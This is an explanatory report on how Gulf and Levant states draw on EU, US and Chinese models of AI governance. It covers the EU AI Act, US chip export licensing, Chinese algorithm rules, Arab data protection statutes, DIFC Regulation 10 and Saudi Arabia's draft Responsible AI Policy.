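# How Gulf and Levant states choose among EU, US and Chinese models of AI governance

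## The three models and the ways a state adopts them

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, licences and contracts that governments use to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. The Arab states of the Gulf and the Levant began writing theirs in the late 2010s, mostly as national strategies and ethical guidelines, and have drawn heavily on the European Union, the United States and China. The Gulf states are the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. The Levant here covers Jordan, Lebanon, Syria and the Palestinian territories. Israel matters here only as a party to agreements that some of these states have also signed.

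The ten states differ greatly in wealth. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar can finance data centres that are large by world standards, while Lebanon and Syria struggle to supply electricity reliably. But none makes advanced AI chips, and all depend on foreign companies for much of their hardware and software. A foreign "model" of AI governance is therefore partly a legal template that a ministry can copy and partly the terms on which a supplier will sell.

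### The European Union: duties that grow with risk

The EU AI Act of 2024 works much like European product-safety law. The requirements a company must meet before selling an AI system depend on what the system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act prohibits practices at the top level, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and real-time biometric identification by police in public places. The next level, high risk, includes scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding on loans. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and event logs, and arrange for human oversight. For limited-risk systems, users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and generated content must carry a machine-readable mark. All other systems, which make up most AI, are minimal-risk and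 have no new requirements.

These levels apply to uses, but a large language model has many. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter for general-purpose models; the member states and the European Parliament added one during negotiations, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026). *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation ready for regulators, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model openly, including the weights, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

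The Act classifies the most capable models as posing systemic risk. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, presumes that a model falls into this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and it can change the threshold. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out extra duties for these models, starting with evaluation. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also lists adversarial testing, mitigation of systemic risks, reporting of serious incidents and cybersecurity.

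Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, well under half the threshold. The estimate uses a common rule of thumb that multiplies six by the number of parameters (180 billion) and the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text (3.5 trillion). The threshold is a crude measure, though. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *The EU AI Act* (2026) that a small "student" model can absorb many of a larger "teacher" model's abilities and stay below the threshold, because the Commission's guidelines don't count the teacher's computation.

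Article 2 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems when someone uses the output in the EU. A Saudi company that uses AI to rank job candidates for a client in Madrid would therefore be covered, even without an office in Europe. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

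It is unclear how far the rule on output reaches. Slaughter and May gave the example of content that an AI system produces in India and someone later shares on social media in the EU. Under the Commission's transparency guidelines, incidental or unforeseeable use should not by itself trigger the duties, but a provider still has to guess what proof would satisfy a regulator. Companies that adapt someone else's model face less risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that fine-tuning a general-purpose model does not automatically make a company its provider, so many of the Gulf firms that tune foreign models for Arabic should avoid a provider's duties.

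The timetable has slipped. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Its recitals blame late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The calendar now runs as follows:

- The bans on the original eight practices have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025.
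- Disclosure duties and the general enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026.
- A ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026.
- Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028.

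The Omnibus also replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a softer duty to support their learning. The delay probably matters more to a government thinking of copying the Act, because the high-risk rules are the part it would most naturally copy, and they are not yet in operation.

### The United States: few rules for developers, licences for chips

The United States has no federal statute like the AI Act, and the White House has opposed the state laws that come closest. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. California, which has enacted more AI rules than any other state since 2016, stood to lose the most, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

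CAISI, a testing centre inside the US national standards institute, evaluates the most capable ("frontier") models for national-security risks before release, under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a further voluntary scheme, under which a developer may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on their cyber capabilities. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. An official later said that the scheme was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

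To ship advanced AI chips abroad, an exporter may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. The exporter first finds its product's code on the control list, which is 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for the servers that contain them. The code and the destination determine whether the shipment needs a licence. In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement for AI chips, which had applied to shipments to China, to many other countries, including all six GCC members, Jordan and Lebanon. If a licence is required, the exporter files an application that names the buyer, the final user and the intended use. BIS consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy, then approves the application, with or without conditions, or refuses it. The chip remains under US jurisdiction after delivery, so the buyer may also need permission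 to send it to a third country.

The conditions on a licence let Washington govern how exported chips are used. BIS said in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). By that logic, a Chinese company that rents computing time in a Gulf data centre receives no export. Washington can close much of this gap by specifying in the licence who may use the chips, how the operator must screen its customers and who may inspect the building. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set general terms, with caps on chips for individual countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May and has since made arrangements country by country, including a July 2026 rule for the UAE.

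For eighteen days in June 2026, Commerce also applied export controls to AI models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS can send a single company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. On 12 June Commerce sent such a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use the new Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce withdrew the requirement altogether on 30 June, in a letter that Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes.

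The legal basis was thin. One of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every country, which Mayer Brown called unprecedented. According to the Harvard essay, it is hard to say what crossed the border, because a person who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or code. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that no other department had reviewed the measure and that the law required no such review. Such measures create a supply risk for governments that run public services on American models, and no contract with the developer can remove it.

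### China: filing, content duties and labels

China has no single AI act either. Its regulators, usually led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, have written a separate rule for each technology as it spread. The Provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, created the algorithm filing system. A company whose recommendation service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch.

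The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, build on that register. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites subversion of the state. Article 7 requires training data to come from lawful sources. Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion, which in practice has served as pre-launch approval for public chatbots. Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover laboratories, companies' internal tools or models offered only to foreign customers.

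Since 1 September 2025, China has also required AI-generated content to carry a visible or audible label and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden mark and warn users when they find it. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has one article on AI, which commits the state to support research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthen ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Developers' detailed duties remain in the regulators' measures, not in this article.

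Chinese AI law mostly governs what people in China see and read, and its content requirements make little sense outside a one-party state with its own list of forbidden subjects. An Arab government could still adopt the filing system with its own list. So far, though, China's influence in the region comes more from its companies, which supply network equipment, cloud services, cameras, and capable models that anyone can download. Beijing also promotes its approach through international bodies, including the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025.

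### Four routes of influence

Foreign rules can enter a country through copied text, technical standards, access conditions, or companies that follow a foreign law because they want to do business in that market.

Copying text is the simplest way to adopt a model. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial law, rewrote its data protection law in 2020 using concepts from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it named as one of its models when it announced the law. Copying commits a state to little, because the legislature can change the words later and the regulator can decline to enforce them. Many of the region's AI texts are soft law, meaning strategies, principles and guidelines that set expectations but carry no penalties.

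States can also adopt parts of the EU model through technical standards, though this route attracts less attention. The Gulf's common toy-safety rules rest on a European standard, EN 71, which the GCC's standards body reissues under its own number, so a factory that meets the Gulf standard has largely met the European one. The AI Act also relies on standards. A high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised European standard counts as complying with the matching requirements of the Act. There is very little to adopt yet, because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one such standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's researchers.

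An access condition is a duty that a state or company accepts to get foreign chips, models or investment. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42 in 2024, the deal came with a binding security agreement, backed by assurances to the US and UAE governments. Such duties may never become law, so someone who reads only the UAE's published laws would miss them. They are also harder to drop than legal text copied from abroad, because the supplier can cut off access.

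A foreign law can also affect a state through firms' compliance, without any decision by that state. Anthropic decided to watermark its models' text worldwide and explicitly linked the decision to the AI Act. A reader in Muscat now gets watermarked text whether or not Omani law requires it. Slaughter and May cautioned that running a separate version of a model for each region takes a great deal of computing power, so saving money may explain the decision as well as European law does.

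The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad. Its two forms, firms applying EU rules worldwide and other states copying them, correspond to two of these routes. As of September 2026, Slaughter and May judged the evidence that the AI Act is having this effect to be mixed. South Korea has enacted a law with risk tiers and transparency duties, and Brazil has proposed one. But the US federal government, the UK and China have preferred lighter regulation, and much of the international debate has moved to the cyber risks of frontier models, which the Act does not directly address.

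### What counts as evidence of borrowing

Some Arab AI policies look European, but it is hard to show that their drafters borrowed from Europe, because both may have drawn on a common source. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. All ten of the states and territories covered in this report belong to UNESCO. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and the G20, which includes Saudi Arabia, adopted its own version that year. All of these documents include fairness, transparency, accountability and human oversight, so finding those principles in a Gulf charter is almost no evidence of European influence.

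Even a specific match may not show which model a state drew on. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The EU took this definition almost verbatim from the OECD, so a drafter in Amman who uses it may have drawn on either source. A ban on social scoring could likewise come from the AI Act or from UNESCO's Recommendation, which also rejects the practice. A rule that AI-generated images must carry a hidden mark could come from the EU or from China, where the duty started almost a year earlier.

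Shared wording or structure is good evidence of copying when it is so arbitrary that two drafters would be unlikely to invent it separately. Examples include the figure of 10^25 operations and a list of prohibited practices in the Act's own order. Such features can also help date the copy. A text with tiers of risk and no chapter on general-purpose models probably follows the Commission's 2021 proposal, and a list with only the original eight bans probably predates the Omnibus of July 2026.

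A government's own statement of its sources is direct evidence, but officials like to cite prestigious models and may have used them very little. Foreign drafters are another sign, since a consultancy or law firm that advises several governments can reuse the same clauses, but these contracts seldom become public. Timing is mainly useful for ruling out borrowing, because a text that came out before its supposed model cannot have copied it. A later date proves much less, since a Gulf state may have taken a European rule from its neighbour's statute without consulting the European original. A claim of borrowing is reasonably safe when the texts share an arbitrary detail and there is also a stated source or a known drafter, but it is only a guess when it rests on a general likeness and a plausible date.

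## European data protection law in Arab statutes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since May 2018, governs how organisations collect and use information about identifiable people. A bank that scores borrowers with an AI system has to comply because it is processing personal data, even though the GDPR is not an AI law. Arab data protection laws work the same way. Saudi Arabia's applies whenever someone trains, tunes or runs an AI system on personal data, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026).

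Seven of the states covered here passed such laws between 2016 and 2023:

- **Qatar:** Law 13 of 2016, in force since 2017.
- **Bahrain:** Law 30 of 2018, in force since August 2019.
- **Lebanon:** Law 81 of 2018, in force since January 2019.
- **UAE:** Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021, in force since January 2022. The government has never issued the executive regulations that companies need in order to apply it.
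- **Saudi Arabia:** a law of 2021, amended in March 2023 and in force since that September. It became fully enforceable on 14 September 2024.
- **Oman:** Royal Decree 6/2022, in force since February 2023 and fully enforceable since 5 February 2026. The Sultan amended it substantially in September 2026.
- **Jordan:** Law 24 of 2023, in force since March 2024, with a grace period that ended in March 2025.

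Syria followed in 2024, months before the Assad government fell, and Kuwait has relied on rules from its telecoms regulator.

The table sets out five provisions. A "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The table omits Lebanon because its law follows an older, largely French approach, in which organisations declare their processing to the economy ministry or get a permit.

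| | Lawful bases | Automated decisions | Impact assessment | Transfers abroad | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Consent and five others, including "legitimate interests" | Right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects; three exceptions | For high-risk processing | Approved countries, safeguards or narrow exceptions | Independent authority |
| Qatar | Consent or a lawful purpose of the controller | No specific right | Review of safeguards before new processing | Allowed by default | National Cyber Security Agency |
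| Bahrain | Consent and others, including legitimate interests | Right to ask for reconsideration by other means | No general duty | Approved countries, permits or exceptions | Justice ministry, standing in for an authority |
| UAE (federal) | Consent and a list of exceptions, without legitimate interests | Right to object and to human review; three exceptions | For high-risk processing | Approved countries, contracts or exceptions | No working regulator for private firms yet |
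| Saudi Arabia | Consent and others, including legitimate interests for non-sensitive data | Explicit consent beforehand | For a list of activities, including automated decisions | Allowed if the data stay protected and state interests are safe | SDAIA, the state's data and AI authority |
| Oman | Explicit consent, with a few exceptions | Right to object and to human review | Controllers must identify risks | Usually consent and a check on the recipient | Transport and communications ministry |
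| Jordan | Consent and a list of exceptions | Right to object to profiling on limited grounds | No general duty | Recipients with equal protection, or exceptions | Council chaired by the digital economy minister |

### What the drafters copied, and from whom

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Middle East's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security* (2025) describes the Qatari, Saudi and UAE laws as largely in line with the GDPR. For Saudi Arabia, JD Supra's *Saudi Arabia Finalised PDPL Regulations* lists concepts also found in the GDPR, including lawful grounds, data subject rights and impact assessments. But data protection laws everywhere share these concepts, so the similarity alone is weak evidence that the GDPR was the model.

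The deadline for reporting data breaches is better evidence of borrowing, because the number is arbitrary. The GDPR gives a controller 72 hours to notify the regulator, and Saudi Arabia uses the same deadline. *An Overview of Oman's Personal Data Protection Law* (Al-Harthy, 2026) notes that Oman does too. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard also judged the core concepts of the Saudi data transfer rules to be "heavily inspired" by the GDPR.

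Bahrain's article on automated decisions probably draws on the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, either directly or through another country's law. The article covers systems that assess a person's performance at work, finances, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct, and the directive contains nearly the same list.

A state that copies a neighbour's version of a European rule also copies the neighbour's changes to it. Oman's 2026 amendments appear to draw on the UAE's 2021 law. They define automated processing as processing by a program or system that operates either fully independently or partly so, with limited human supervision. The UAE law has a definition in almost the same words, while the GDPR has none. Both laws also require the controller to include the "human element" in the review of a decision. Jordan's right to object similarly matches Qatar's. Both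 cover processing that is unnecessary, excessive, discriminatory, unfair or unlawful, whereas the GDPR frames the right differently.

### Where the laws depart from the GDPR

Consent matters more in several of these laws than in Europe. Under the GDPR, a company can often process data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud, that the person's own interests don't outweigh. Saudi Arabia left this basis out of its original law and added it later for non-sensitive data. Oman still has no general legitimate-interest basis. Its original law also had an unusual exemption for companies that handled data to perform a contract, which freed them from the whole law. According to the law firm CMS's *Oman updates its personal data protection law*, the September 2026 amendments exempt them only from the need for consent, so they must meet the other duties. For health, biometric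 and other sensitive data, a controller in Oman generally needs a permit from the ministry, a requirement with no equivalent in the GDPR.

Saudi Arabia's rule on impact assessments is arguably wider than Europe's. The GDPR requires an assessment where processing is likely to create a high risk, including when an organisation uses automated processing to evaluate people systematically and makes decisions with serious effects. The Saudi regulations require one for any activity that involves decisions based on automated processing, and for any that uses new technologies, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia issues Implementing Regulations to the Personal Data Protection Law* (2023). Read literally, the Saudi rule covers most commercial AI that handles personal data.

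The GDPR restricts transfers abroad to protect the people whose data leave the EU. The Saudi rules do this too, but they also bar transfers that would harm the Kingdom's national security or "vital interests", according to Mondaq's *Saudi Data Protection Law Updates on Implementing Regulations and Data Transfer*. Crowell & Moring describes the Saudi law as imposing strict data localisation, meaning that companies must keep personal data in the country. That description fits the original 2021 text better than the current rules, which permit transfers that meet the conditions. Separate rules can still require local storage of government and other regulated data. The rules may change again, as SDAIA opened a consultation in October 2026 on amendments that would clarify the provisions on storing personal data, according to Al Watan's *سدايا تطرح تعديلات لائحة حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2026). Saudi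 Arabia's draft law on foreign data centres deals with the reverse case, foreign data stored in the Kingdom.

Judging by its fines, Oman's drafters seem to have worried more about data leaving the country than about consent. The consolidated text on Decree (2022), an online library of Omani law, sets fines of 500 to 2,000 rials (about $1,300 to $5,200) for processing data without valid consent and 100,000 to 500,000 rials for transferring it abroad unlawfully. The smallest fine for an unlawful transfer is fifty times the largest for processing without consent, whereas the GDPR puts both offences in the same band of fines.

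The statutes differ most from the GDPR in how they treat the state. The GDPR applies to public bodies except in national security and policing, and a separate EU directive covers the police. Oman's law exempts government bodies carrying out their legal functions, along with any processing that protects national security, the "public interest" or the state's economic and financial interests. The UAE's federal law also excludes public entities. Saudi Arabia's law covers public bodies but lets them process data without consent for security purposes. If a ministry in Oman or the UAE used an algorithm to deny a citizen a benefit, the data protection law would generally not help that person.

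### A refused loan in three countries

The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision made without human involvement. If a bank's AI system refuses a loan this way, Article 22 entitles the applicant to have a person review the decision, to give their own view and to contest it. The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened these rights in two rulings, which a legislature does not adopt merely by copying Article 22. In 2023 the court held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In 2025 it held that the applicant can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used.

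In Saudi Arabia, a loan applicant's main protection is consent, which comes before the decision. It must be explicit when it covers credit data or decisions based solely on automated processing, according to PwC's *KSA Personal Data Protection Law Series*. In practice, the applicant will probably have given it by ticking a box on the form. After a refusal, they can ask for a copy of their data, have errors such as a wrong salary corrected, and complain to SDAIA, but the law gives them no right to a human review. These rights do little for an applicant who was refused because of a bad model rather than incorrect data.

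In the **UAE**, a bank customer's right to challenge an automated decision depends on where the bank is located. The federal law lets people object to such a decision and have a person review it. However, the law does not apply to credit data that sector legislation already covers, according to DataGuidance's *United Arab Emirates*, so a customer of an ordinary Emirati bank probably can't use that right and has to rely on the central bank's rules.

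A bank in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone, falls under the zone's 2020 data protection law, which openly drew on the GDPR. Its customers can object to a solely automated decision unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2024). The GDPR has the same three exceptions, in the same order and nearly the same words. A bank could invoke the contract exception when lending, but it would have to argue that automation was necessary and not merely cheaper.

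**Oman** now offers the applicant the most protection on paper. Under the amended Article 14, the applicant can object "in all cases", and the bank must involve a person in the review. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, but Oman's definition also includes systems that work under limited human supervision. A bank therefore could not avoid the duty by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. The Omani right also has no exception for contracts or consent. But it does not expressly entitle the applicant to an explanation, and the executive regulation that should supply the details dates from 2024, before the right existed. If the bank ignores the objection, the applicant has 30 days from learning of the violation to complain to the ministry. The usual fine for breaking Article 14 is 5,000 to 10,000 rials. If a company's management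 or officials committed the offence on its behalf, a court can fine the company up to 100,000 rials (about $260,000), which a large bank could easily absorb.

### Regulation 10 and the free zones

The DIFC's data protection rules address AI more specifically than any of the national laws do. Its Regulation 10 took effect on 1 September 2023, according to Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023). The regulation covers any machine-based system that processes personal data with some autonomy, for purposes set by people or by the system itself, and produces output from the data.

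The regulation adapts the GDPR's division of responsibility. The "deployer", who directs the system or benefits from it, has a controller's duties. The "operator", who runs the system for a deployer, has those of a processor, the GDPR's term for a contractor that handles data on a controller's behalf. The full text in AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023) then adds duties that the GDPR does not have in this form:

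- Users must get a clear notice when they first use the system. It must describe the system's purposes, its outputs and the limits within which it can set further purposes of its own.
- On request, an affected person must get evidence of the algorithm that makes the system seek human intervention when its processing may lead to unfair or discriminatory results.
- Nobody may use a system commercially if it can set its own purposes outside limits that people have defined.
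- For certain high-risk processing, the deployer must appoint an Autonomous Systems Officer, and the system must meet the audit and certification requirements of the DIFC's data protection commissioner.

The last rule permits the high-risk use only if the commissioner "has established" those requirements, so read literally, it bans such systems until the requirements exist. The DIFC seems to have recognised that firms needed more clarity. In June 2026 it proposed amendments on certification and the officer's role, as Dayanand reported in *DIFC gives firms 30 days to respond to new AI data rules*.

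Regulation 10's foundations are more European than its AI content. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) traces the regulation's concepts to the OECD's guidelines and to British and EU data protection law. The regulation lists codes that a system's designers may follow, including those of the OECD, UNESCO and the US standards institute NIST, but none from the EU. The word "deployer" could come from the EU's AI Act, since the European Parliament had put it into its version that June, but the term was already common enough that this is weak evidence.

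The free zones have good reasons to copy Europe more closely than the federal government does. The DIFC and the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) work in English under common law, and many of their tenants are foreign firms that already comply with the GDPR. Crowell & Moring add that zone regulators tend to enforce more strictly than mainland ones to keep their international credibility.

Copying European law closely may also help the zones receive personal data from Europe. The European Commission can declare a foreign jurisdiction's protection adequate, which lets companies send personal data there without special contracts, but it has not done so for any of these states. The UK has a similar procedure and named the DIFC as a priority for it in 2021. A strict law also restricts the government less inside a zone, because it applies to the banks and law firms there and leaves the interior ministry's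 databases unaffected.

### Enforcement and the other binding rules

Saudi Arabia has the most visible enforcement record among the national laws. SDAIA's committees issued 48 decisions in 2025 confirming violations and imposing penalties, including for disclosing personal data without legal justification, according to Riyadh Daily's *Personal Data Protection Law Committees to Impose Penalties on Confirmed Violations*. More fines and warnings followed in 2026. Akhbaar24's *سدايا" تغرّم وتنذر جهات خالفت نظام حماية البيانات الشخصية* lists marketing without consent, failing to report leaks within 72 hours and failing to appoint a data protection officer. None of the reported categories of violation concerns an automated decision, so it is hard to guess how SDAIA would treat the refused borrower.

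The UAE's federal law is close to dormant. Eduverse's *UAE — Personal Data Protection Law (Federal Decree-Law 45/2021)* (2026) reports that a search of the official legislation portal in September 2026 found no executive regulations. Companies have six months from the publication of those regulations to comply, so under the statute's text that period has not begun. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) reports that the UAE Data Office, which was supposed to enforce the law, never became fully operational. In June 2026 the government folded it into a new federal authority, which the market expects to finish the regulations. Meanwhile, the commissioners of the DIFC and ADGM have been issuing decisions and sanctions. Oman's ministry has been able to enforce the whole law only since February 2026, so it is too early to judge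 enforcement there.

Data protection laws are no longer the only binding rules on AI in Qatar and the UAE. Qatar's central bank issued mandatory AI guidelines in 2024 that require financial firms to get the bank's approval before using a high-risk system. The UAE has issued a decree-law on AI in federal bodies, as Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026) reported on 8 December 2026. Federal bodies must assess an AI system's risks, keep its decisions under human review and tell a person when it played a substantial part in a decision with legal effect on them. The decree-law does not apply to private companies, free zones, or tools that only generate content, analyse information or make suggestions. The federal data protection law has nearly the opposite scope, since it covers private companies but not the state.

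For a private company outside finance, the data protection law is usually the only binding law that applies broadly to its AI systems. Saudi Arabia's draft Responsible AI Policy has not changed that. But data protection laws apply only when a system handles information about identifiable people, so a model that controls a desalination plant could be dangerous and still fall outside them.

### The missing independent regulator

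Arguably, none of these states has adopted the European model, because that model depends on a regulator that the government can't command. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to supervise data protection. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled against Austria partly because the official who managed the data protection commission's daily business was a civil servant supervised by the federal chancellery.

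None of the national regulators in the table would pass that test. Oman's is a ministry, a minister chairs Jordan's council, and the UAE's new authority reports to the Cabinet. Saudi Arabia's *Personal Data Protection Law* (official English text, Ministry of Investment, 2025) leaves the choice of regulator to a Council of Ministers resolution, so the government can replace the regulator without amending the statute. The government chose SDAIA, which also promotes AI and runs major government data systems, so it would have to investigate itself if one of those systems broke the law.

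The objection seems right about protection against the state, and the exemptions for public bodies support it. It is weaker for the private sector. A government can want banks and retailers to handle data properly without wanting a regulator to oversee its own ministries, and the 48 Saudi decisions suggest that a regulator that isn't independent will still act against controllers that break the rules. These states have mostly adopted Europe's rules for companies. The borrower in Riyadh may lose little by this, since SDAIA has no obvious reason to shield a private bank, but someone whose data the interior ministry has misused has much less reason to expect help.

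## Saudi Arabia's draft Responsible AI Policy

Saudi Arabia has no AI statute. It has governed AI mainly through soft law from SDAIA, the state's data and AI authority. By September 2026 the country had more than 12 governance tools, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The draft Responsible AI Policy, which SDAIA put out for consultation in April 2026, goes further than the earlier texts: it would ban some AI systems and require developers to get SDAIA's approval before releasing others.

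### From ethics principles to mandatory duties

A Cabinet resolution of December 2019 made SDAIA the main authority for regulating, developing and overseeing AI, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) describes three agencies under SDAIA: the National Data Management Office, which writes the rules; the National Information Center, which runs the state's data infrastructure; and the National Center for AI, which develops and deploys AI.

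Saudi Arabia's first general text on AI was a set of ethics principles. A spokesman told Al-Eqtisadiah that SDAIA began work on them in 2021 and issued them in 2022. A new version followed in September 2023, according to Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*. The seven principles, which include fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, are too common to show that they came from a particular source.

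The 2023 document also sorts AI systems into four levels, from "little or no risk" to "unacceptable risk". Its example for the lowest level is a spam filter, which the European Commission also uses to illustrate minimal risk. It says high-risk systems should undergo "conformity assessments", a term from EU product law. SDAIA probably took the scheme from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. But according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, the principles name the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST and the international standard ISO 23894 as examples of methods that organisations may rely on.

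None of this was binding. SDAIA added guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes, also without penalties, before it drafted the Responsible AI Policy.

### Still a draft

SDAIA published the draft on Istitlaa, the government's consultation platform, and invited comments from government bodies, companies, non-profit organisations and the public, as reported in Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Invites Public, Entities to Share Views on Responsible AI Policy Draft*. The consultation ran from 3 April to 3 May 2026, according to *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026) by Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of technology regulation. DGA Group gives the dates as April to June, so SDAIA may have extended the consultation.

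The Policy was almost certainly still a draft in early September 2026, although sources disagree about its status. DGA Group lists it among instruments that SDAIA and other regulators had issued by July. It labels several of the others as drafts but not the Policy, although its own table records only a consultation. The OECD's database entry *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), dated 8 September, gives the status as "Proposed or under development" but also reports early outcomes, as if the Policy were in use. Those outcomes concern surveys and awareness, not the registration or approval of AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists no step after the consultation closed on 3 May.

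The Policy's legal force would be uncertain even after adoption. The OECD entry lists it as binding, while CMS describes SDAIA's frameworks as non-binding unless another enforceable law supports them. Article 38 of the Basic Law of Governance, the kingdom's constitutional text, allows punishment only on the basis of Islamic law or a statute. SDAIA may therefore need a royal decree before it can fine anyone for violating the Policy, unless the violation also breaches an existing law such as the data protection law.

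### What the draft would require

The draft covers every organisation and individual that develops, uses or publishes AI applications in Saudi Arabia. SDAIA would set up four risk tiers: critical, high, limited and minimal. Nobody could release a critical-risk system. The developer of a high-risk system would have to submit safety reports and the results of technical safety tests, and could release the system only once SDAIA had accredited them. SDAIA would publish a register of AI systems by risk level and run a sandbox where companies could test products under supervision. It could also suspend critical-risk and high-risk systems and take "deterrent measures" against providers that break the rules.

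The table compares these powers with the EU AI Act, China's rules on algorithms and generative AI, and the NIST framework, a voluntary 2023 guide that divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

| | Saudi draft | EU AI Act | China | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Four, which SDAIA fills | Four, largely fixed in the Act | None; separate rules for each technology | None; each organisation sets its own tolerance |
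| Bans | Critical-risk systems | Nine listed practices | Mainly forbidden content | None |
| Before release | SDAIA accredits reports and tests for high-risk systems | Provider usually assesses its own high-risk system | Security assessment of public services that could sway opinion | Voluntary testing |
| Register | Systems by risk level | Public database, mainly of high-risk systems | Filing of algorithms that could sway opinion | None |
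| Stopping a system | SDAIA can suspend it | Authorities can order correction, withdrawal or recall | Regulators can suspend a service | No power |
| Marking output | Watermarks in all AI outputs | Machine-readable marks on synthetic content | Visible or audible labels and hidden metadata | No duty |
| First to comply | Large companies and high-risk sectors | Depends on the type of system and duty | Depends on the rule | Nobody |

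The EU legislature wrote the list of banned practices into the AI Act, so a company can object in court if a regulator applies the list too broadly. The Saudi draft leaves the classification to SDAIA, which would let the authority react quickly to a new danger, but it could also move a company's product up a tier without any change in the law.

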